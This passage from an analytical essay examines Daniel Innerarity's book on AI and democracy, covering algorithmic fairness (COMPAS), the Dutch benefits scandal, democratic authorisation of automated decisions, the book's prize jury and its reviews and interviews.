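Innerarity's objection does not apply to a system of this kind, because citizens still reconsider their views themselves, but it does apply to an agent left to vote alone. Even if the agent guessed correctly that the driver would change her mind, she would not have faced the parents' objections herself, and she would have no reasons of her own to offer the neighbours who lose by the decision.

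### Fair by which standard?

A city can afford one new tram line. A line through the suburbs would save 10,000 commuters four minutes each, or 40,000 minutes a day. A line to a poor estate would save 600 residents forty minutes each, or 24,000 minutes. A program working correctly would select the suburbs if it were set to save the most time, and the estate if it were set to help the people with the longest journeys.

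Innerarity illustrates the conflict with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher risks almost twice as often as white people. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and they are mathematically compatible.

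When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program for predicting reoffending can match all three of these measures across the groups: the share of reoffenders it catches, the share of its warnings that are correct, and the share of other people it wrongly flags. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the program catches 80% of the reoffenders and 80% of its warnings are correct. In group A it issues 50 warnings, of which 10 are false, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people who do not reoffend. In group B it issues 20 warnings, of which 4 are false, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 80 who do not reoffend. To wrongly flag 20% in group B as well, the program would have to flag 16 people who do not reoffend alongside the 16 reoffenders it catches, and only half of its warnings there would be correct.

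A human judge who predicts reoffending faces the same mathematical conflict, so the conflict isn't evidence that people decide better than programs. Either way, somebody has to choose which error matters more, and Innerarity is right to call this a political choice.

He also compares the difficulty to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem applies to ballots and parliaments as much as to software, so it supports his argument only if debate can change people's rankings before anyone combines them, as he hopes deliberation will.

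### Ability and authority

The city could not decide what its streets are for just by collecting more data. Planners can treat a street as a channel for traffic or as a place where children play and shopkeepers trade, and this choice determines which measurements matter. Innerarity calls such situations ambiguous, because people disagree about the problem as well as the solution. He also calls politics contingent, meaning that political arrangements could always have been different and people can change them again. In his view, politics begins when it is still unclear what to do after the experts have reported and the calculations are complete.

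Innerarity gives the example of the system that assigns New York's pupils to schools. It can satisfy as many family preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix, and people have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In *El gobierno de los algoritmos*, he defines political questions as those that only value judgements can resolve, and concludes that the choice of what to compute cannot be made by computation.

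A program that only allocates school places cannot question its goal, but a language model can list rival goals, argue for each and recommend one. This still leaves open why anyone should be bound by its recommendation, which is a question about authority.

Innerarity argues from both AI's limited ability and democratic legitimacy, without always keeping the two apart. In his article on the "epistemic impossibility" of an AI takeover, he presents the limit as one of ability. A takeover could happen, he explains, but AI would be a poor substitute and would decide the central issues of politics badly. Later in the article, he writes that democracy's ultimate legitimacy comes from popular authorisation, not from the quality of its decisions. By 2024 he was calling the final argument for democracy "decisional" instead of epistemic, because citizens hold the power to decide, however well or badly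 they use it.

The claim about machines' ability is a forecast that weakens as they improve. Suppose a system produced transport plans that residents, looking back after ten years, consistently judged better than their council's. Those residents could no longer argue that it made bad decisions, but they could still object that it lacked authority because nobody had asked them.

But people can delegate authority. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and a city could vote to let a program set its bus timetable or even its whole transport plan. Innerarity allows for this when he writes that algorithmic governance can be democratic only if the people have expressly authorised its aims and procedures in a political act. He also insists that politics must keep the power to alter those aims. His argument therefore establishes that automated decisions need a mandate that voters can withdraw,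 however capable the machines become. This is a weaker claim than saying that automated decisions can never replace democratic ones.

One argument about knowledge would also hold even if machines improved. Following Spinoza, Innerarity told UOC that people are unlikely to all keep making the same mistake, and that democracy makes this even less likely because it allows opposition and free criticism. If three independent reviewers each miss an error one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same score, the extra reviewers add little. Even a very accurate system would repeat its rare mistakes in every office that used it, so outside critics would still be useful.

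### Is the reflective citizen a fiction?

Ana Sofía Cardenal, the professor who interviewed Innerarity for UOC, asked whether the fully autonomous, reflective citizen his argument depends on was viable or just a useful fiction. She noted that radio and television had raised the same fears about autonomy and that opinion had always been open to influence. Innerarity replied with his diagnosis of digital hysteria, which does not answer her question.

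Innerarity could have given a better answer, since his argument only requires that citizens sometimes revise their wishes when other people challenge them, not that they be free from influence. Television viewers could at least dispute a broadcast they had all seen, but a recommendation system shows each user a different selection.

When Cardenal asked whether deliberative democracy was a necessary fiction too, Innerarity agreed, but said it helps to limit the mere adding up of interests. He admitted that he does not really know how to achieve it. This weakens his argument, because comparing a real algorithm with an imaginary debate is as unfair as comparing it with an ideal official. The real alternative to the city's program may be a consultation that forty residents attend. Innerarity can still reply that residents can improve a poor debate, for instance by choosing participants by lot,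 and can vote out a council that ignored them, whereas a record of their journeys gives them no such opportunity.

Cardenal also suggested that many people now recognise only the legitimacy that comes from results. Innerarity has met educated democrats who are starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all", and he wants the political system to deliver more and scholars to defend procedures better. When Cardenal worried that he was describing things that had not happened yet, he answered that algorithmic governance is "unstoppable", which seems at odds with his motto that things need not be so.

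### The officials in the Dutch benefits case

Innerarity cited the Dutch benefits case to Cardenal as evidence that the trouble has already begun. He blamed the case on an algorithm that misread language mistakes and on the lack of a human to notice them, but the investigations contradict both claims.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and the model treated foreign nationality as one of the risk factors, according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic machines*. The injustice continued even though a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand. The reviewer received no information about why the score was high, as Amnesty explained in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

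The model was also only one part of the affair, a small but important one according to Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal found in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, but also ministers, the parliament that had passed such strict rules and the administrative courts that had upheld them for years.

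These findings also weaken the comfort that Innerarity takes from Spinoza, because officials, ministers and judges kept making the same mistake together. Open criticism by parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually exposed it, but too late for many families. The government resigned in January 2021.

Innerarity is more careful in his written work than he was in his remark to Cardenal. In his article on fairness, he calls it a human bias to think that only algorithms are biased and that involving more people will fix them. The Dutch reviewers needed to know the reasons behind each score and to have the authority to forgive an honest mistake.

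### Control through delegation

Innerarity wants a form of control between the illusion of total control and giving control up, one that keeps the digital world governable without ruining the performance that people automate things for. According to Urteaga, Innerarity asks in the book's ninth chapter how far, and under what conditions, delegation can count as control. A city that sets the goals of its bus-scheduling software, caps its budget and can switch it off may well control its buses better than one whose overworked officials draw up every timetable by hand.

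Innerarity draws an analogy with the Red Flag Act of 1865, and later British laws show the kind of control he has in mind. In 1896 Parliament allowed light vehicles to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Registration and driving licences followed in 1903, compulsory insurance in 1930 and a driving test in 1935. Society came to trust drivers at higher speeds by setting rules on who could drive, what they had to prove and who paid for damage.

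The history is less reassuring about how long rules take to arrive. Seventy years passed between the flag law and the driving test, and by then thousands of people were dying on British roads every year. A faulty benefits model can also harm applicants across a whole country at once, whereas a badly driven car injures only people nearby.

Voters cannot supervise a delegated decision if nobody can tell them how it was made. The book distinguishes intentional, objective and emergent opacity, and Innerarity told UOC that each type requires a different level of transparency, though he named no measures there. A similar division by the sociologist Jenna Burrell helps explain why no single remedy is enough. If a company hides its model to protect its business, a law can compel it to open the model to auditors. If people lack the technical knowledge to read code, publishing it helps them only when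 experts examine it for them. If even the makers cannot explain a learning system's results, an institution can test those results across different groups or refuse to use the system for serious decisions.

A council can vote on the aim of its transport program and keep the power to change it. For systems that nobody can make neutral, Innerarity suggests in his articles using diverse decision-making teams, conducting blind reviews and restricting the systems to matters without serious consequences. Under that restriction, the Dutch tax authority should never have used its model on family incomes. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in the Netherlands because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). A state can impose such a halt on its own offices without the agreement between rival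 powers that Innerarity considers unimaginable.

In his articles, Innerarity does not specify which consequences are too serious, how often voters should renew a mandate, or which body may cancel one, and an administration would need to know this before buying a system.

In *El futuro de la democracia*, Innerarity (2026) returns to the democracy of recommendations and to "predicting the past" in short sections with those titles. In the opening chapters, he warns that decisions taken now could make it impossible to change course later. This gives his account of delegation a test it needs, one that would count against any automation that voters could not reverse. He also writes that individuals' errors grow large only where the system around them fails, which describes the Dutch scandal better than the description he gave Cardenal.

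## The Eugenio Trías prize, the reviews and the press

On 26 November 2024, a jury awarded the book, then still a manuscript, the third Eugenio Trías essay prize, worth 8,000 euros. The prize honours a Barcelona philosopher who died in 2013. The publisher Galaxia Gutenberg runs it with a centre for the study of Trías's philosophy at Pompeu Fabra University.

The opening pages of Innerarity's book list the jury. Victoria Camps, emeritus professor of moral and political philosophy at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, chaired it. The other members were the philosopher Marina Garcés, the literary scholar Antonio Monegal, Miguel Trías, Joan Tarrida and Eugenio Trías's son David. The same six people served on the jury the year before, when David Trías had no vote, according to La Marea's *Ana Carrasco-Conde gana el premio Eugenio Trías de ensayo* (2023).

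According to America Reads Spanish's *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*, the jury called the book "an original and reliable contribution on a highly topical subject". The jury also praised Innerarity for avoiding "catastrophic" (presumably catastrophist) positions and for asking how far AI shapes democracy, political decisions and communication.

The book's calm tone was welcome in a debate full of apocalyptic forecasts, but it isn't evidence that those forecasts are wrong. None of the jurors is known for work on AI, so their word "reliable" is better support for Innerarity's political philosophy than for his account of machines. He could consult two specialists who advise his chair in Florence, the computer scientist Amparo Alonso Betanzos and the AI researcher Emilia Gómez. He thanks both in the book, but they may not share his conclusions.

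### A publisher on the jury

Joan Tarrida acquired the Galaxia Gutenberg imprint in 2011 and is its managing director, publisher and principal shareholder, according to *Joan Tarrida*, a profile by the Portuguese association of publishers and booksellers (APEL). Galaxia Gutenberg lists him as publisher and editorial director. Tarrida helped choose the winner and therefore stood to earn money from its sales.

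Galaxia Gutenberg's *II Premio de Ensayo Eugenio Trías* (2022) gives the rules of the previous edition. Authors submit an unpublished essay in Spanish of at least 150 pages. The publisher, the university centre and the Trías family choose the jurors. Authors may enter under a pseudonym, but the ordinary procedure is to email a file that gives the author's name, so the jurors can usually tell whose work they are reading. The winner receives 8,000 euros in place of an advance on royalties, and Galaxia Gutenberg publishes the book. If the third edition kept these rules, the prize was partly a publishing contract.

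Galaxia Gutenberg had already published Innerarity's *La sociedad del desconocimiento* in 2022 and *La libertad democrática* in 2023, and it brought out *El futuro de la democracia* in May 2026. The two earlier winners, Agustín Fernández Mallo and Ana Carrasco-Conde, had also published with the firm before they won. Writers who already know a publisher are more likely to enter its competition, so this need not mean favouritism. Tarrida had one vote in five, or in six if David Trías could vote this time, so he could not have outvoted the others.

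Such arrangements are common in Spain, where Planeta and Anagrama also award prizes to unpublished books and then publish them. The prize shows that Camps, Garcés and Monegal, who have reputations to lose, were willing to endorse the book. But they compared it only with the other manuscripts submitted, so the prize doesn't show how it ranks among the books on AI and democracy already in print.

The publisher's description of Innerarity's book, which booksellers reproduce, also credits him with avoiding catastrophist positions. News of the jury's reasons came from the publisher, Galaxia Gutenberg, too, so finding this praise in both a news item and a bookseller's page probably doesn't mean finding two independent opinions.

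### Urteaga's review

Searches found only one review of the book, by Eguzki Urteaga of the University of the Basque Country. It appeared on 8 January 2026 in *Athenea Digital*, a social science journal at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Innerarity holds a research post at Urteaga's university through the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque. Colleagues often review each other's books, and at a large university the two may hardly know each other, but Urteaga's introduction of Innerarity mentions Ikerbasque and leaves out the university, so a reader could easily miss the connection.

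Most of the review summarises the fourteen chapters in order, largely in Innerarity's own words. Urteaga gives his verdict in the final paragraph. He finds the subject timely and the analysis subtle, and he admires Innerarity for accepting how complex AI is and how hard its effects are to determine. In his view, Innerarity avoids both the pessimism of people who fear technology and the optimism of those who love it. He credits the book with analytical rigour and lucidity, and considers it essential reading.

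The publisher's description also promises "rigor analítico", the same phrase Urteaga uses. The phrase is common in Spanish, and he may well have reached the same opinion independently. But he doesn't show what makes any particular argument rigorous, dispute any of Innerarity's claims, or compare the book with a rival theory, such as a Marxist account or a defence of applied ethics. His review is therefore much better evidence of the book's contents than of its quality.

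Urteaga's review needs checking even as a summary. In his introduction, Innerarity asks how to combine the benefits of automation with the principles of self-government at the core of the "democratic" organisation of societies. Urteaga quotes this passage with "bureaucratic" in place of "democratic". This is surely a slip, but it replaces what Innerarity wants to protect with something he thinks may threaten it. Innerarity also writes that automated political decisions follow a logic of replacement "to some extent", but the review omits this qualification.

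Urteaga says, as praise, that the book raises more questions than it gives categorical answers. Innerarity would probably accept this, since Urteaga reports that he describes critique as a questioning of accepted assumptions that is almost never fully satisfied. In the book's conclusion, Innerarity adds that AI is at a stage of hopes and fears, when it is too early for anyone to assess its overall effects.

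But Innerarity also aims to develop a theory of democratic decision-making in an environment shaped by AI, which makes Urteaga's remark a more serious criticism than he seems to intend. A theory has to answer some of the questions it raises. A council deciding whether to automate its housing list already knows the matter is complicated, and would want to learn from a theory which parts of the decision it may hand over and which it must keep.

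### Musk, Thiel and the politics of haste

The press mostly covered the book by interviewing its author. The Spanish news site infoLibre did so on 1 April 2025, and the magazine Ethic published Pedro Silverio's conversation with him on 24 April. The Open University of Catalonia later published its own interview, after one of its research centres invited him to speak. The university's page also promotes its research, so it isn't independent journalism. The final question was about the university's own use of technology in teaching, and Innerarity replied that students can learn to think critically online as well as in a classroom.

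Silverio (2025) observed that technology gurus had promised a happy Arcadia thirty years earlier but now seemed to be apostles of the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic current of thought with admirers in Silicon Valley. He asked Innerarity whether it made sense to go on trusting them. In reply, Innerarity named Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as examples of what he called post-democratic techno-solutionism, the idea that democratic values and procedures cannot solve the world's great problems.

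Innerarity admitted that democracies struggle with climate change and economic inequality, but he denied that the solution was to give up democratic debate and the time it takes. He called technological acceleration a threat to the democratic tradition and said that people must fight it. He said that the old dispute between right and left has given way to one between haste and deliberation.

He had some grounds for choosing these two men. Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Musk was leading a drive to cut the US federal government when the interview appeared, and his critics accused him of bypassing Congress. Musk fits the description less well on AI itself. In 2023 he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause, though he also founded an AI company that year.

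The letter is awkward for Innerarity too, since he rejects a proposal meant to give people time to think. If politics now divides people in a hurry from people who want to think first, he is closer to the signatories than his introduction suggests. He could reply that he objects to haste in politics and that a parliament can deliberate while engineers keep working. That position is consistent, but it depends on parliaments deciding before the technology makes their decisions irrelevant.

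His remark about left and right goes too far. In the same interview he hopes that automation will bring less work and a fairer distribution of it. Suppose software lets an insurance company do the same business in half the hours. Its owners could keep the savings, or its staff could work shorter weeks for the same pay. People on the left and right will disagree about which is better, however long they deliberate.

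### Other things the interviewers asked

Silverio also asked whether rule by algorithms leads to technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines how society develops. Innerarity said a central idea of the book was that people should stop imagining a battle between humans and machines, a picture he blames on science fiction. He explained that algorithms learn so well because they interact with people, and that the important issue is the inequalities within that interaction, which can involve domination and exclusion. A video site, for example, learns from its viewers' choices while viewers choose from what it offers, but only the company can see the whole record and change the rules.

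Silverio suggested that leaving decisions to AI would be close to populism, because both promise simple solutions to complex problems. Innerarity took up the idea, saying that people are being offered a seductive computational solution when some problems call for empathy, common sense and a view of the whole. The comparison works only in part. Populism and government by algorithm share an impatience with parties and parliaments, but populists claim to speak for ordinary people against the experts, whereas a government that relied on algorithms would give experts more power.

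Innerarity's answer about the demos, the people who govern themselves in a democracy, adds most to the book's political argument. He said that it is out of date to think of sovereignty as ending at a state's borders, since decisions now affect people in other countries and future generations. This makes his demand for popular authorisation harder to meet. If a benefits office in Spain uses a model from California, claimants can vote against the Spanish minister but have no vote over the rules that bind the Californian company. Innerarity did not tell Silverio how a wider demos would vote or who would belong to it.

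In the UOC interview, Cardenal pressed Innerarity harder than Silverio did. Her doubts about the reflective citizen and about deliberation are more critical than anything in Urteaga's review. He also told her that the world's problems call for knowledge more than good will, and that they are largely problems of ignorance rather than weak leadership. This is in tension with his view that politics begins where expert knowledge ends. If ignorance were the main obstacle, better data and machines would help more than he usually allows. But he may mean ignorance that only debate can cure, such as officials not knowing how a rule affects the people who live under it.

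Cardenal brought up the moratorium, ethics codes and opacity, while Silverio instead brought up jobs and the technology billionaires. Silverio also said that generative AI merely arranges words according to rules of syntax. Innerarity did not dispute this, although language models learn from examples rather than from a list of rules.

Neither interviewer asked about the chapter on parliament, which is a pity because the book is about self-government. Urteaga's summary suggests that the chapter starts from the idea that people seldom question technologies because they work without drawing attention. Technologies also appear neutral, which makes people even less likely to question them, and they often seem too complex to regulate and too powerful to refuse. An interviewer could have asked what elected representatives should do about this.

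The two interviews also covered little of the chapter on data, though it is closer to the everyday work of a public administration than a remark about Musk. According to Urteaga, Innerarity argues that data analysis can help to meet public and private needs but may reinforce prejudices and stereotypes, and he wants the present euphoria to mature into a more balanced understanding.

### Missing reviews and translations

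Searches by title and in El País, Letras Libres and Revista de Libros found no signed review in a newspaper or magazine, and no sustained criticism of the book anywhere. The searches did not cover El Cultural, La Vanguardia or El Correo by name and may have missed reviews, so they don't show that critics ignored the book or that they all agreed with it. Innerarity writes regularly for El País, El Correo and La Vanguardia, according to Revista IDEES's *Daniel Innerarity*, so a favourable review in any of them would come from a paper that publishes him.

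A second academic review, *Reseña del libro Inteligencia artificial y democracia, de Daniel Innerarity* (Pérez Morales, 2025), discusses a different work by Innerarity on a similar subject. It appeared in a Mexican education journal in July 2025, a few months after *Una teoría crítica* came out, and is easy to mistake for a review of that book.

No translation of *Una teoría crítica* was found either, though nobody searched specifically for one. Bloomsbury's 2024 English book, *A Theory of Complex Democracy*, is a translation of a 2019 work. A Brazilian institute published a Portuguese translation of the Ethic interview two days after the original. The closest substitute in English is Innerarity's 2023 article on the "epistemic impossibility" of an AI takeover of democracy, which defends much the same thesis as the last chapter of *Una teoría crítica*.
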